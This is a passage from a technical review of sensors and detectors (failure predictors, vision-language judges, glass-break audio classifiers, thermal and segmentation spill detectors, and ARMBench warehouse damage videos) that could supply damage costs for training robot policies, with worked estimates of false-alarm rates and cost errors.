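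The false alarm rate that Zhu and colleagues report depends heavily on how one counts alarms. By the 60th action, their detector had raised at least one alarm in 51% of the runs that went on to succeed, so training that penalized every alarm would penalize about half of all successful runs. Using only the score at the 60th action reduced false alarms to 12.5%, but recall also fell, from 84% to 71%. At those rates, if one run in a hundred failed, about 5% of the flagged runs would be failures.

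These detectors mostly respond to problems in the policy's behaviour. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals, one of which works best when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements, and the other when the policy repeats the same attempt endlessly. In one of the false alarms that Zhu and colleagues examined, the robot paused briefly while grasping and then finished the task. In one of the missed failures, the robot barely moved for over a hundred actions and ran out of time. That run counts as a failure even though the robot was too still to break anything. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) investigates whether the internal signals can be split into separate features tied to recognisable events. If one of these features tracked dropped objects, for example, it would be a more useful damage signal than the overall failure score.

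### Vision-language models as judges

The other recent approach is closer to FINO-Net because it assesses the scene. It uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters to determine whether a robot had completed a step, given a description of the step and images from before and after it.

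Real failures are scarce, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that collecting enough of them can be expensive and unsafe. Pacaud and colleagues created artificial ones instead. In a simulator, they made the gripper stay open, miss the object, pick the wrong one or put it in the wrong place. With recordings of real robots, they sometimes kept the images and changed the instruction, for example by pairing a video of a robot putting a spoon in a bowl with the instruction to put it next to the bowl. In other cases, they replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have done nothing. This produced over 36,000 examples, including faulty plans.

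The resulting model judged 86%, 77% and 85% of actions correctly on three sets of real recordings not used in its training. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 without any such training, reached 80%, 77% and 79%. The lead is modest, and newer general-purpose models may have closed it. Several specialised detectors did far worse outside their own data. RoboFAC, for example, scored 54% on the second set, where half of the examples are failures.

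Pacaud and colleagues also used the model to check a real robot's work and trigger up to three retries. The robot's successes rose from 34 to 44 out of 60 under normal conditions, and from 9 to 38 when a person moved or swapped objects during the task. Without the special training, the same model also helped after disturbances, but it reduced successes under normal conditions from 34 to 28 because it couldn't reliably distinguish success from failure. False alarms can therefore lower a robot's success rate even when they only trigger a retry.

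### A failed task is not a damaged object

All of these newer detectors predict or judge whether the robot did its task. Gu and colleagues' 13 real tasks include pressing a button and unfolding a cloth, where a failure usually harms nothing. None of the failures Pacaud and colleagues created involves damage. FAILURE is older and smaller but comes closer to covering damage. Excluding its 22 misses, it has 150 failures in which the robot hit, tipped or spilled something, though no label records whether anything broke.

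Using task failure as a cost would also be pointless in the simplest case. Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and the cost is 1 whenever a perfect detector reports a failed task. The expected cost J_C is then 1 − J, and the training objective becomes

J − λJ_C = J − λ(1 − J) = (1 + λ)J − λ

For any multiplier λ, the policy with the highest reward J also has the highest value here, so the cost doesn't change which policy is best. With an imperfect detector, the cost adds only the detector's errors. Early warnings of task failure can still make training faster. Huang and colleagues report that with their detector a policy reached the usual performance with 2.9 times fewer interactions with the simulator. However, the policy was still learning the same task and wasn't learning to do it more gently.

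A cost for damage has to identify episodes in which the robot completes its task but harms something on the way. Fan and colleagues found these to be common in simulation, at least by their rules. FAILURE can't teach this distinction, because any action with a spill or collision is labelled as failed, so its successes include neither. A vision-language model is more flexible, since developers can ask it about damage directly, whether or not the robot completed the task. They have started to use pretrained models in this way during training. However, the accuracies of 77% to 86% are for judging whether the robot did what it was told, and they may not hold for detecting damage such as a crack in the base of a glass.

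## The sound of breaking glass

Inceoglu and colleagues recorded the sound of collisions and spills, but their network has no output for breakage. Classifiers for breaking glass come mostly from audio surveillance, where researchers try to detect emergencies from sound alone. Breaking glass is one of the easier sounds to detect in that field's tests, but they rarely involve a robot, whose motors hum and whose gripper often makes dishes clink without harming them.

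### What a shatter looks like

When a glass shatters, cracks run through it within a fraction of a millisecond and set off vibrations at nearly all frequencies at once. Because the fragments are small and stiff, they then ring at high frequencies as they hit the floor and each other.

A spectrogram, which the SlipSense model also used, shows sound as a picture, with time running left to right, frequency bottom to top, and brightness showing the strength of each frequency. A shatter appears as a bright vertical stripe followed by high-frequency streaks that fade as the ringing stops. A motor's hum appears as steady horizontal lines, mostly near the bottom.

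The stripe alone isn't enough to identify glass. *Fine-grained Soundscape Control for Augmented Hearing* (2026) reports that a detector for 20 kinds of sound tended to confuse breaking glass, hammer blows, door knocks and gunshots, because all four are short bursts across many frequencies. In *A New Approach to Real Time Impulsive Sound Detection for Surveillance Applications*, Arslan (2019) tested a simpler detector, which flags any window of about 8 milliseconds that is much louder than the 30 windows before it. It reacts to any bang, so a surveillance system uses it only to select moments for a classifier to examine.

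### Glass in the DCASE challenge

DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) is a series of research competitions in sound recognition. In one task of the 2017 challenge, participants had to find breaking glass, gunshots and crying babies in 30-second recordings. In *DCASE 2017 Challenge Setup*, Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues (2017) explain how they made these recordings. They took 139 glass breaks from Freesound, a website where people share sounds, and trimmed each to the sound of the break, which lasted 1.16 seconds on average. For the backgrounds, they used recordings from 15 kinds of places, including homes, cafés and trains. A program then chose a background and a glass break, and added the break to the background at a random moment. Half of the clips contained only background.

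The program also varied the loudness of the event relative to the background:

ratio in decibels = 20 · log₁₀(A_event / A_background)

Here A is the average (root-mean-square) amplitude. The three settings were +6, 0 and −6 decibels, so the amplitude of the glass sound was about twice, equal to or about half that of the background.

Mixing produces exact labels with almost no manual work, because the program records when it inserts each sound. People only had to trim the original sounds once, and participants could then generate as many labelled clips as they wanted. But the labels cover only the inserted sounds, and DCASE had to correct its first release because a few backgrounds already contained crying babies. The clips also reuse many of the same sounds. In the development data, which participants used to build their systems, the 250 test clips with glass used only 43 different breaks.

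The organisers ranked the systems by their event-based error rate:

error rate = (misses + false alarms) / number of real events

A detection counts as correct if its start is within 500 milliseconds of the true start. A detection outside that range counts as two errors, a miss and a false alarm. A system that never reports anything has an error rate of 1, and one with many false alarms can score even worse. DCASE published these results on the evaluation recordings, with F1 scores in brackets:

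| System | Glass breaking | Baby crying | Gunshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.380 (79.1%) | 0.804 (66.8%) | 0.728 (46.5%) |
| Winner, from the company Cochlear.ai | 0.048 (97.6%) | 0.152 (92.2%) | 0.192 (89.6%) |

With 250 glass breaks, these error rates correspond to 95 errors for the baseline and 12 for the winner. The baseline's two scores imply that it missed 70 breaks and raised 25 false alarms.

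The baseline network was small and processed only 0.12 seconds of sound at a time, about a tenth of a typical break. Like FINO-Net, the winning network had recurrent layers, so it could also use the ringing after the onset. It probably also benefited from additional training mixtures.

The baseline's error rate for glass was 0.22 on the development data and rose to 0.38 on the evaluation clips, which the organisers made in the same way but from new sounds. The sounds in a robot's kitchen would differ from the training data much more than those clips did.

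### Newer models and busier scenes

Researchers still use the 2017 task. *A Neuromorphic Trigger for Efficient Audio Event Detection* (2026) tests a system on it and reports that the Cochlear.ai network had the lowest error rate among the challenge entries it compares. But detecting one event against a background recording is fairly easy, and recent work on other recordings shows how much additional sounds can affect detection.

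The 20-sound detector in *Fine-grained Soundscape Control for Augmented Hearing* had an average F1 score of 0.923 when one of its target sounds was present and 0.847 when five were present at once. Most of this moderate drop occurred between one sound and two.

*Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers tested a classifier on ESC-50, a public collection of 50 kinds of sound with 40 clips of each. On the original clips, the classifier detected breaking glass with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.68. When the researchers added speech 5 decibels louder than the clip, both fell to zero. Filtering out the speech first raised precision to 0.46 and recall to 0.42. The classifier averaged only 0.69 across all 50 sounds without speech, so speech may well affect better models less. Still, people talk near household robots, and a detector that stops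 working whenever they do would miss a lot of damage.

Audio language models answer questions about recordings, so a developer could ask one whether something broke instead of training a glass detector. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs* (2026) tests several of these models, including Audio-Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. As the number of sounds in a clip rose, the models missed more of the sounds present and reported more sounds that were absent. The wording of the question also affected the results.

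The same study examines clips where a model correctly identified at least three-quarters of the sounds present. The rate of false reports on these clips was at most 0.3 percentage points lower than the overall rate. A model that recognises real breakage well may therefore still report breakage that never happened, so developers need to test for missed breakage and false reports separately.

### False alarms per hour

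A false positive rate per clip means little without the length of the clip. The conversion is

false alarms per hour = false positive rate × clips per hour

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per clip, a detector that checks every second of sound would raise 36 false alarms per hour, because it processes 3,600 clips in that time. With 30-second clips, the same rate would give 1.2 per hour.

Suppose a robot makes 120 attempts per hour, each lasting 30 seconds, and breaks a glass in 1% of them, or 1.2 times per hour. If the one-second detector caught every break, only about 3% of its alarms would be real. The Cochlear.ai network would do much better. It made 12 errors on glass in 500 clips, or 4.2 hours of sound. If half of those errors were false alarms, it would raise 1.4 false alarms per hour, and slightly less than half of its alarms would be real. The measured cost would then be about twice the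 true rate of breakage, even if the network worked as well on the robot as it did in the challenge.

False alarms often come in runs, which makes their effect somewhat easier to limit. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes a phone system that detects screams and calculates that a 1% false alarm rate amounts to about 15 minutes of false alarms per day. The system uses this clustering to filter out more false alarms. In a test with volunteers, it sent an average of one false alert every three to four hours. A robot's training program could similarly penalize at most one breakage per episode, so that a run of false alarms counts only once.

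Glass breaks much more often in the test recordings than it would in a kitchen. *Sound event detection in the DCASE 2017 Challenge*, the organisers' later analysis, describes the target events as "very rare", but the glass clips contain 60 breaks per hour. The rate is even higher in MIVIA, another surveillance dataset. Its test recordings contain 1,800 glass breaks, or more than 200 per hour, according to *An Analysis of Untrained Deep Reservoir Networks for Audio Surveillance* (2026).

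Developers can measure the false alarm rate on a real robot without breaking anything. They could let the robot handle dishes for a few days, and if every dish is still intact afterward, every alarm was false. Measuring recall is harder, because someone has to break glasses near the robot or rely on mixed recordings.

### Moving the microphone to a robot

A test in an apple orchard gives some idea of how much accuracy a sound classifier can lose on a robot. Spears, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Visual Contact Classification for Tree Structures in Agriculture*, wanted a robot to tell whether its gripper was touching a leaf, a twig or a trunk. They attached a contact microphone and a camera to a hand-held probe and made 250 recordings by pushing it into apple trees. They mounted the same sensors on a robot arm and made another 50 recordings for testing.

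The robot's motors and diesel generator added vibrations that the probe recordings didn't contain. The team tried to prepare for this by filtering out background noise and mixing motor noise into some of the training data. The classifiers that used only sound or only images had been highly accurate on the probe's recordings. On the robot, sound alone reached an F1 score of 0.53 for the four classes (leaf, twig, trunk and no contact), compared with 0.28 for random guessing. Adding images raised the score to 0.74 in the results table, although the abstract gives 0.82.

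Detecting whether there was any contact was much easier, with an F1 score of up to 0.92 from sound alone. That score is probably too high, because the team labelled contact by the loudness of the same recordings. But the pattern is plausible, and it is a problem for damage detection because a robot that handles dishes touches things constantly, so its detector has to recognise the kind of contact. A shatter is more distinctive than the rustle of a twig, so a glass detector might lose less accuracy in the move.

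*MicCheck* (Oh, Inui and colleagues, 2025) tests a setting closer to a kitchen. The team clipped a cheap wireless microphone into a robot's gripper and trained a classifier to recognise nine objects by the sound of tapping, knocking, pressing and dragging. It classified 92.9% of one-second clips correctly and made no errors on the glass cup or the ceramic mug. However, the team cut longer recordings into clips before dividing the clips into training and validation sets, so clips from the same recording may be in both. Mesaros and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping all sounds from each Freesound user in the same set.

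In another experiment, Oh and colleagues had the robot shake a bottle cap and sort it by whether a screw rattled inside. The robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with a screw and 6 of 10 without. The team attributes some of the errors to noise from the motors or the surroundings.

None of these experiments involved breakage, and Mao and colleagues used their fingertip microphones, described earlier, only to estimate contact and slip. How well a glass detector would work on a robot can therefore only be inferred from harmless sounds and surveillance recordings.

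The position of the microphone matters too. Spears and colleagues note that contact microphones pick up little wind or speech, because they respond to vibrations in solid material. One inside the gripper would therefore avoid much of the interference from nearby conversation, but would probably miss a glass that slips out and shatters on the floor. An ordinary microphone on the robot's body would pick up the shatter, along with other sounds in the room.

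### Clinks, other materials and quiet cracks

Clinking dishes are likely to cause many false alarms because a clink, like a break, has a sharp onset and a high-frequency ringing tail. But an intact glass rings at a few steady frequencies, whereas falling fragments produce many, which keep changing. The café backgrounds in the 2017 task probably include some clinking from across the room, but a robot's microphone may be a few centimetres from the glass. Developers would need to add many close-up clinks to the training data as harmless examples, which a robot can record during ordinary work.

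Other materials sound different when they break. A plastic lid may crack with a short, dull snap, and thick ceramic may break into a few large pieces that hardly ring. A detector trained only on glass could miss both. Training on more kinds of breakage would help, but classifiers have trouble telling these sounds apart. *FoleySet* (2026), a dataset of sound effects, includes a test with 73 kinds of sound. The classifier recognised only about 8% of the recordings of breaking ice and often mistook them for other kinds of breaking. Confusing a broken glass cup with a ceramic one matters little for a cost signal, but a robot that is supposed to crush ice for a drink could be penalised each time as if it had broken a glass.

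Some damage makes almost no sound. If a robot sets a glass down too hard and cracks its base, the thud may drown out the crack. Even the quietest breaks in the 2017 task had half the amplitude of the background, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would catch fainter sounds. A detector that missed every hairline crack would distort training in the same way as one that missed every spill of clear water.

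A robot might find some of these cracks by tapping each glass after putting it down, since a cracked glass usually rings more dully than an intact one. Oh and colleagues showed that a robot with a gripper microphone can distinguish objects by such taps, but they didn't compare cracked and intact versions of the same object. Tapping would also lengthen every episode, and could break the glass if the robot taps too hard.

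## Liquid on surfaces

Unlike a breaking glass, water running across a table makes almost no sound, so a robot has to find most spills by sight. Liquid is one of the hardest things to recognise in a camera image. Some recent detectors classify a whole image as "spill" or "no spill", while others mark every pixel that shows liquid. Marking pixels gives more information, but turning them into a cost still takes several steps, because the marked pixels can include water that is still in a glass.

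### Why liquid is hard to see

Image recognition works best on things with a stable shape and surface. Liquid takes the shape of its container or spreads out, and clear liquid shows whatever lies beneath it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Segment Liquids in Real-world Images* that the same liquid can look transparent, reflective or opaque depending on the lighting and viewing angle. According to the standard optical formula, still water reflects about 2% of the light when the camera looks straight down, so the image mostly shows the table. When the camera looks from 10° above the surface, the water reflects about 35%, and the reflection of a window or lamp may cover part of the table.

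Depth cameras don't help much in detecting spills. Many of them project infrared light and calculate distances from its return, but liquid bends this light, as *Self-supervised Transparent Liquid Segmentation for Robotic Pouring* (Narasimhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains. A puddle is also only a few millimetres thick, so even an accurate depth image would barely distinguish it from the table.

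### Looking for heat

Yeghiyan, Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting spills using thermal imaging*, tried a thermal camera, which measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. This radiation depends on temperature and material, so a cold drink can stand out from a warmer floor even if it is transparent. Water also warms and cools slowly, so the contrast lasts for some time.

The team mounted a thermal camera (a Topdon TC001) and a webcam (a Genius WideCam F100) on a remote-controlled robot and collected 4,000 images, half from each camera and half showing a spill. They spilled water, Coke, red juice and yellow juice on porcelain tiles in an atrium and on polished concrete in another room. The puddles were about 5 to 30 centimetres across.

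For the classifier, they took VGG19, an image network that others had already trained on a large dataset, and retrained its last five layers. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and then tried the classifier live on the robot:

| Input | Test images | Live trials | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 100% | 100% | 44 ms |
| Colour | 98.8% | 100% | 55 ms |
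| Both, side by side | 100% | 60% | 47 ms |

The choice of network made little difference. Ten other pretrained networks scored between 98.9% and 100% on the test images. The thermal version takes 44 milliseconds per image, or about 23 images per second, on a laptop with a powerful graphics chip. Its speed probably comes from using smaller images, since the colour images had nearly five times as many pixels.

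The test scenes hardly differed from the training scenes, because the test images and live trials used the same two rooms and four liquids as the training images. The team also trained a separate thermal model for each combination of room and liquid, but tested each model only on its own combination. Training in one room and testing in the other would have been much more informative, and the team already had the images to do it.

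The 100% score is uncertain even for those rooms. The test set is a tenth of the thermal images, or about 200, and about 100 of those show no spill. Zero false alarms in 100 images is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%. Images of the same puddle may also have ended up in both the training and test sets. The side-by-side version also scored 100% on its test images but got only 60% right in live use, and the team doesn't explain the drop.

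Yeghiyan and colleagues kept heat sources and foot traffic out of the images, and they suspect that the classifier may only have had to detect whether the thermal image was uniform. They expect heaters, sunlight and warm machinery to cause false alarms. A kitchen table rarely has a uniform temperature, because it holds mugs of tea, warm plates and patches of sunlight, and the robot's own motors also give off heat.

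They also expect the detector to miss liquid that has reached the temperature of the floor, which happens fastest in thin films. They cite an earlier thermal method that was reliable when the liquid was at least 5°C warmer or cooler than the background. Water from a glass that has stood on the table all morning may well differ by less than that. A detector that finds spilled hot coffee but misses this water makes the kind of systematic error described earlier.

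### Marking liquid pixel by pixel

A segmentation model outputs a mask, an image of the same size as the input that marks which pixels show liquid. The mask shows where the liquid is and how much of the table it covers, which a classifier with one answer per image can't show.

Li and colleagues built a dataset called LQDS to train such models. It contains 5,000 photographs from the internet and from phone cameras, with hand-drawn masks for 14 classes of liquid, including water, coffee, honey and chemicals. The annotators marked only the liquid, not glass walls, straws or spoons. The team used 4,200 images for training and 800 for testing.

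The usual score for a mask is intersection over union:

IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one mask

Suppose a puddle covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,000 pixels, 750 of them correctly. The two masks share 750 pixels and together cover 1,250, so the IoU is 0.6. A model with this score can miss a quarter of the puddle and mark the same amount of dry table.

The team's model, LQDM, relies on the edges of the liquid because colour and texture tend to change abruptly there, while the middle of a clear puddle looks much like the table. The model cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other in 20 shared layers. It then splits into a mask branch, which predicts the liquid's whole area, and a boundary branch, which predicts its outline. The boundary branch needs no extra annotation because a program can draw the outlines from the existing masks.

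Each branch has a set of queries, which are lists of numbers that the model uses to pick out regions of the image. In each of the last eight layers, a step called cross-attention passes information from the boundary branch to the mask branch:

new mask query = old mask query + Σ wⱼ · vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from boundary query j, and wⱼ is its weight, which is larger the better the query matches the mask query. If the mask branch's prediction of a puddle's edge is uncertain, it can therefore use information from the part of the boundary branch that has found that edge. Finally, the model compares the mask queries with each pixel's features to identify which pixels are liquid.

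LQDM reached a mean IoU of 59.3% over the 14 classes. EoMT, the best of the 17 earlier models that the team retrained on LQDS, reached 52.0%. SAM3, a general model that finds things from a text description, reached 16% without training on LQDS.

Most of the improvement over EoMT didn't come from the edges. Li and colleagues started from EoMT and added one change at a time:

| Version | Mean IoU |
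|---|---|
| EoMT | 52.0% |
| With different pretrained weights | 56.5% |
| With the boundary branch as well | 57.9% |
| With cross-attention as well | 59.3% |

The boundary branch and cross-attention together added 2.8 points, but this gain depended on how heavily training weighted errors in the outline. The full model scored 59.3% with a weight of 200 and 56.0% with a weight of 100, which was slightly less than the version without a boundary branch. The team apparently compared these weights on the test images, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

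The mean IoU is too strict for a spill cost in one way, because it counts coffee labelled as tea as an error. Tea scored only 16%, perhaps because it looks like other drinks, while water scored 76%. A cost signal could ignore the type of liquid, and the mean IoU probably understates how well LQDM separates liquid from everything else. But most of the images show drinks in vessels, and much of the water is in ponds and pools. The dataset has no class for spills, so its scores don't measure how well the model would find a thin film of water on a table.

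### Masks that nobody has to draw

Drawing 5,000 masks by hand is slow, and earlier researchers found ways to produce them automatically. In *Perceiving and Reasoning About Liquids Using Fully Convolutional Networks*, Schenck and Fox (2017) had a Baxter robot pour heated water while a thermal camera and a colour camera filmed from almost the same position. A program marked the hottest pixels in the thermal image as water and transferred these marks to the colour image as labels. The network learned to find water without the thermal image, so the trained robot needed neither a thermal camera nor hot water.

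To label about 1,000 pours in this way, they insulated the source containers, swapped the target containers after each pour so that the used ones could cool, and dipped the lid of a mug in cold water between pours.

Schenck and Fox also generated 10,122 simulated pours. The labels for these came from the simulator, which tracks all the water, including water hidden behind the wall of a cup. All the labels for the real robot came from the thermal camera. Training on the simulated pours beforehand made training on the real ones slightly faster, but the final detector was no more accurate.

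The network had trouble with containers it hadn't seen before. Schenck and Fox measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and is 100% for a perfect detector. With colour images alone, their network scored 95% on the training data and 24% on new containers. The best version, which received greyscale images and the apparent motion of each pixel, scored 49% on new containers. Motion is a useful clue for water being poured, but less so for a puddle, which soon stops moving.

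Narasimhan and colleagues coloured the water instead of heating it. They filmed an empty cup, filled it with green water and had a program mark every pixel that changed. This doesn't work with clear water, because the pixels change too little. They then trained a generative network to turn pictures of green water into pictures of clear water. One part of the training rewarded realistic results, and another kept each patch of the picture similar to the original, so that the water stayed in place. The mask of marked pixels from the green picture therefore also fitted the clear one, and the team could train a segmentation model on the clear pictures and their masks.

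This model reached an IoU of 0.72 on 133 real images of clear water. A model trained on 220 hand-labelled images reached 0.79, and one trained on 22 reached 0.50. For one robot in one place, the method saved at most an afternoon or two of drawing masks, but Narasimhan and colleagues expect it to be worthwhile when the scenes are more varied. The score was 0.84 for fairly full cups and 0.56 for cups with little water, so the method may do poorly on puddles.

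Labels that record only whether an image contains flowing liquid take even less work to collect. Lin, Fu and Xue (2023), in *PourIt!*, collected them by repeating the same pour with a full and an empty container. They trained a classifier on these labels and calculated which parts of each image most influenced its prediction, which gave a rough mask of the liquid. On Schenck and Fox's recordings, this method reached an IoU of 54%, compared with 69% for a model trained on complete masks. The thermal spill images also have yes-or-no labels, so the method might work for puddles too.

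All three groups wanted to control pouring, and their methods leave out spills. When Schenck and Fox's robot missed the container, the water soaked into a towel on the table. They removed this water from the labels because a wet towel looks different from water, and their network therefore learned to treat spilled water as background. Narasimhan and colleagues cropped each image to the cup before searching for water, and Lin and colleagues tracked the stream leaving the container. Researchers could adapt these methods to spills by making new recordings in which they deliberately spill hot or coloured water on a table.

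### From a mask to a cost

A simulator makes it easy to charge for spills. In *SoftGym* (2020), a set of simulated tasks with cloth, rope and water, one task is to move a cup of water, and the reward includes a penalty for the fraction of water spilled. The program calculates this fraction from the position of every water particle. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation* (2024) reuses the penalty for a similar task. On a real robot, the program has only images, and it needs to know where the containers and the table are and what was wet before the robot started:

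new spill = liquid on the table at the end, minus liquid inside containers, minus liquid that was already there

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a dry table and each pixel covers 2 by 2 millimetres, or 0.04 square centimetres. The robot pours water into a glass with a 7-centimetre opening and spills some. The mask then contains 2,210 liquid pixels, of which 960 lie inside the outline of the glass. The other 1,250 lie on the table, so the spill covers 1,250 × 0.04 = 50 square centimetres.

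If the program computed the cost from the whole mask, the cost would be 88, and even a perfect pour would have a cost of 38. The policy could then lower its cost by leaving the glass empty.

Finding the containers also introduces errors. Eppel, Xu and Aspuru-Guzik (2021), in *Computer vision for liquid samples in hospitals and medical labs*, trained one network to outline vessels such as tubes and syringes, and another to mark the contents of each vessel. In one example, the system correctly assigns blood to a pipette rather than to the tube the pipette is standing in. Overall, it found 68% of the liquid pixels. A spill program that subtracted only the liquid such a system found inside vessels would penalize the robot for much of the liquid the system missed. Subtracting everything inside the vessel's outline is safer, but if the system overlooks a glass altogether, the program will count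 all the water in it as spilled.

Small errors at the rim also add up. If the liquid mask extends 4 millimetres beyond the outline of the glass all the way round, the program counts 9 square centimetres of spill after a perfect pour. It could ignore small areas, but it would then miss drips. With a side-view camera, a puddle behind a clear glass lies within the glass's outline, so the program would subtract it.

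Area is also a poor measure of volume. A puddle of 50 square centimetres contains 5 millilitres if it is 1 millimetre deep and 15 if it is 3 millimetres deep. *Robot Pouring* (2025), which analyses the causes of spills, argues that a robot can determine more easily whether something spilled than how much. A cost of 1 for any spill above a threshold such as 10 square centimetres would tolerate most errors at the puddle's edge. But the cost would be the same for a tablespoon of water and a full jug, so it would not train a policy to spill less when it cannot avoid spilling.

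### Puddles from earlier episodes

The image from before the action matters because puddles outlast episodes. Suppose the robot makes three attempts and nobody wipes the table in between:

| Episode | Newly spilled | On the table at the end | Cost from the last image alone | Cost after subtracting the first image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cm² | 50 cm² | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 cm² | 50 cm² | 50 | 0 |
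| 3 | 10 cm² | 60 cm² | 60 | 10 |

Without the first image, the robot is charged 160 for spilling 60, and its faultless second attempt costs as much as the first.

With a yes-or-no cost, one spill makes every later episode count as a failure until someone wipes the table. If the robot spills in 1% of episodes and someone wipes the table after every 100, a perfect liquid detector would report a spill at the end of about 37% of episodes. With a budget of 1%, the multiplier would keep rising even though the policy was already meeting the budget, and the policy might end up hardly pouring at all.

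A pretrained judge model can make the same mistake if it receives only one moment at a time. The judge in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* receives a pair of simultaneous camera views, so it cannot distinguish an old puddle from a new one. Those views are enough to decide whether a state is safe, but a judge that scores episodes would also need at least the first image.

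Subtracting the first image still leaves two possible errors. Yeghiyan and colleagues observed that large puddles kept flowing across the floor and changing shape, so an old puddle can grow during the next episode and be counted again. Water that lands in an existing puddle may add little or no area and not be counted. Drying the table before every episode avoids both errors, but it requires a person to stand by or a robot that can find and wipe up its own spills.

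## Damaged packages in an Amazon warehouse

Researchers staged most of the accidents described so far, for instance by clamping objects in a test stand or pouring water onto tiles. A warehouse robot has accidents during ordinary work because it constantly handles products it has never seen before. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides recordings of a robot arm in a working Amazon warehouse. They include 4,070 videos in which a package came open or fell apart, and about 100,000 harmless activities.

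The arm uses a suction gripper to take one object at a time out of a container of mixed products and place it on a moving tray. Suction holds only the outer surface of a package, so the rest hangs from the lid or side the gripper is attached to. If the tape or glue gives way, the box opens or comes apart in mid-air.

### Two rounds of labelling

A technician operating the robot first labeled each activity as successful or as one of three defects: an opened package, a package that had separated into parts, or a "multi-pick", in which the robot picked up several objects at once. Experts then checked every label. For each damaged package on video, they also marked the first frame that shows the defect.

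Multi-picks account for 7,813 of the 19,303 defect images, but they usually harm nothing, so this report doesn't count them as damage. None of the videos show multi-picks. Of the 4,070 videos, 2,951 show an opened package and 2,165 show a separated one, so in about 1,000 videos the package must have both opened and separated.

The technician's labels probably took little extra work, because a person was already watching the robot to sort out problems. The experts' work was additional. Mitash and colleagues don't report how long it took, but as a rough estimate, if an expert needs ten seconds to confirm a harmless recording and a minute to find the first frame of a defect, the harmless recordings take about 280 hours and the damaged ones about 70. Checking only a sample of the harmless recordings would take much less time, but any damage the technician overlooked in the rest would stay labeled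 as harmless.

With the first-frame label, a trainer can assign a cost close to when the box opened instead of at the end of the episode. But the label marks when the damage becomes visible, which may be after it happened. For example, a tear on the far side of a package might come into view only when the arm turns.

### Far from the stated requirement

Mitash and colleagues trained two networks as baselines. One classifies single images from the cameras around the arm. The other takes 32 frames spread evenly over a video, about five per second, and predicts separately whether the package opened and whether it came apart. The team trained both networks on equal numbers of defective and harmless examples, then tested them on the remaining 30% of the defects plus 10,000 harmless samples.

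| Network and defect | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Still image, multi-pick | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Still image, damaged package | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Video, opened package | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Video, separated package | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Video, both kinds combined | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Typical warehouse requirement | above 0.95 | below 0.01 |

The last row shows what the team says warehouses need. The video network missed 27% of the damage, while the requirement is less than 5%, and its false positive rate was 13 times the limit. The team considers a missed defect more expensive than a false alarm, so a warehouse might accept more false alarms for higher recall. But the results give only one pair of rates per defect, so they don't show how many more false alarms that would involve.

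The combined false positive rate of 0.13 is probably too low, because it equals the average of the rates for the two answers. A warehouse that inspected a package whenever either answer was yes would pull out at least a fifth of its harmless packages.

Still images look like the better choice because they have the same recall and fewer false alarms. However, the experts labelled each image by what it shows, so a package torn at the back counts as harmless in a picture of its front. Adding cameras would cover more sides but also cause more false alarms. If three cameras each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless packages, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 14%.

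### Flaps, halves and closed boxes

Mitash and colleagues don't explain why opened packages were harder to detect than separated ones, but it is probably because opening changes less of the picture. A package that separates becomes two objects, usually with a gap between them. An open flap changes a small part of the outline, and only from some angles. It may also fall shut when the package lands on the tray.

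Shrinking the video makes this worse. The camera records frames 720 pixels high, but this type of network usually takes inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. If the team used that size, a flap 30 pixels wide would shrink to about 9 pixels.

Many undamaged packages also look slightly open, which may explain the false positive rate of 0.23. Plastic bags, for example, have folds and loose ends that flap as the arm swings, and Mitash and colleagues note that defects on them can be hard to see.

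Neither network can detect damage inside a closed box. If a mug breaks in an intact carton, the carton looks unchanged, and the experts would have labelled it harmless too. The recall of 0.73 therefore applies only to visible damage, and recall for all damage must be lower by an unknown amount. Better cameras wouldn't help, but a microphone might pick up the break or a rattle afterwards. A customer's complaint would eventually reveal the damage, but it would arrive days later and wouldn't identify which robot or movement caused it.

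### Damage in the test set and in operation

About 11% of the videos in the test set show damage. In operation the share seems to be far lower. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe a different Amazon robot, which puts items onto densely packed fabric shelves. People checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts and found damage in 244 of them, or 0.24%. A suction arm may well have a different rate, but this figure gives an idea of the scale:

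| | Test set, video baseline | 100,000 attempts, video baseline | 100,000 attempts, requirement just met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 1,221 | 244 | 244 |
| Damaged and flagged | 891 | 178 | 232 |
| Damaged and missed | 330 | 66 | 12 |
| False alarms | 1,300 | 12,968 | 998 |
| Precision | 41% | 1.4% | 19% |

Even if a detector just met the requirement, four out of five of its flags would be wrong. A warehouse could tolerate this, since someone would have to inspect only about 1,200 packages in 100,000. But a training cost that counted every flag as damage would be about five times too high.

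The kinds of damage also depend on the robot. In the stowing robot, the most common cause was items hitting the floor (over 25% of cases), followed by books damaged as the robot pushed them in (14%), light boxes crushed in the gripper (10%), and items already on the shelf damaged by the metal plank the robot uses to make room (6%). Hudson and colleagues credit the robot's two-paddle gripper with avoiding the separated boxes that are common with suction. A detector with outputs only for opened and separated packages has no output for a crushed box or a creased book.

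### Detectors since 2023

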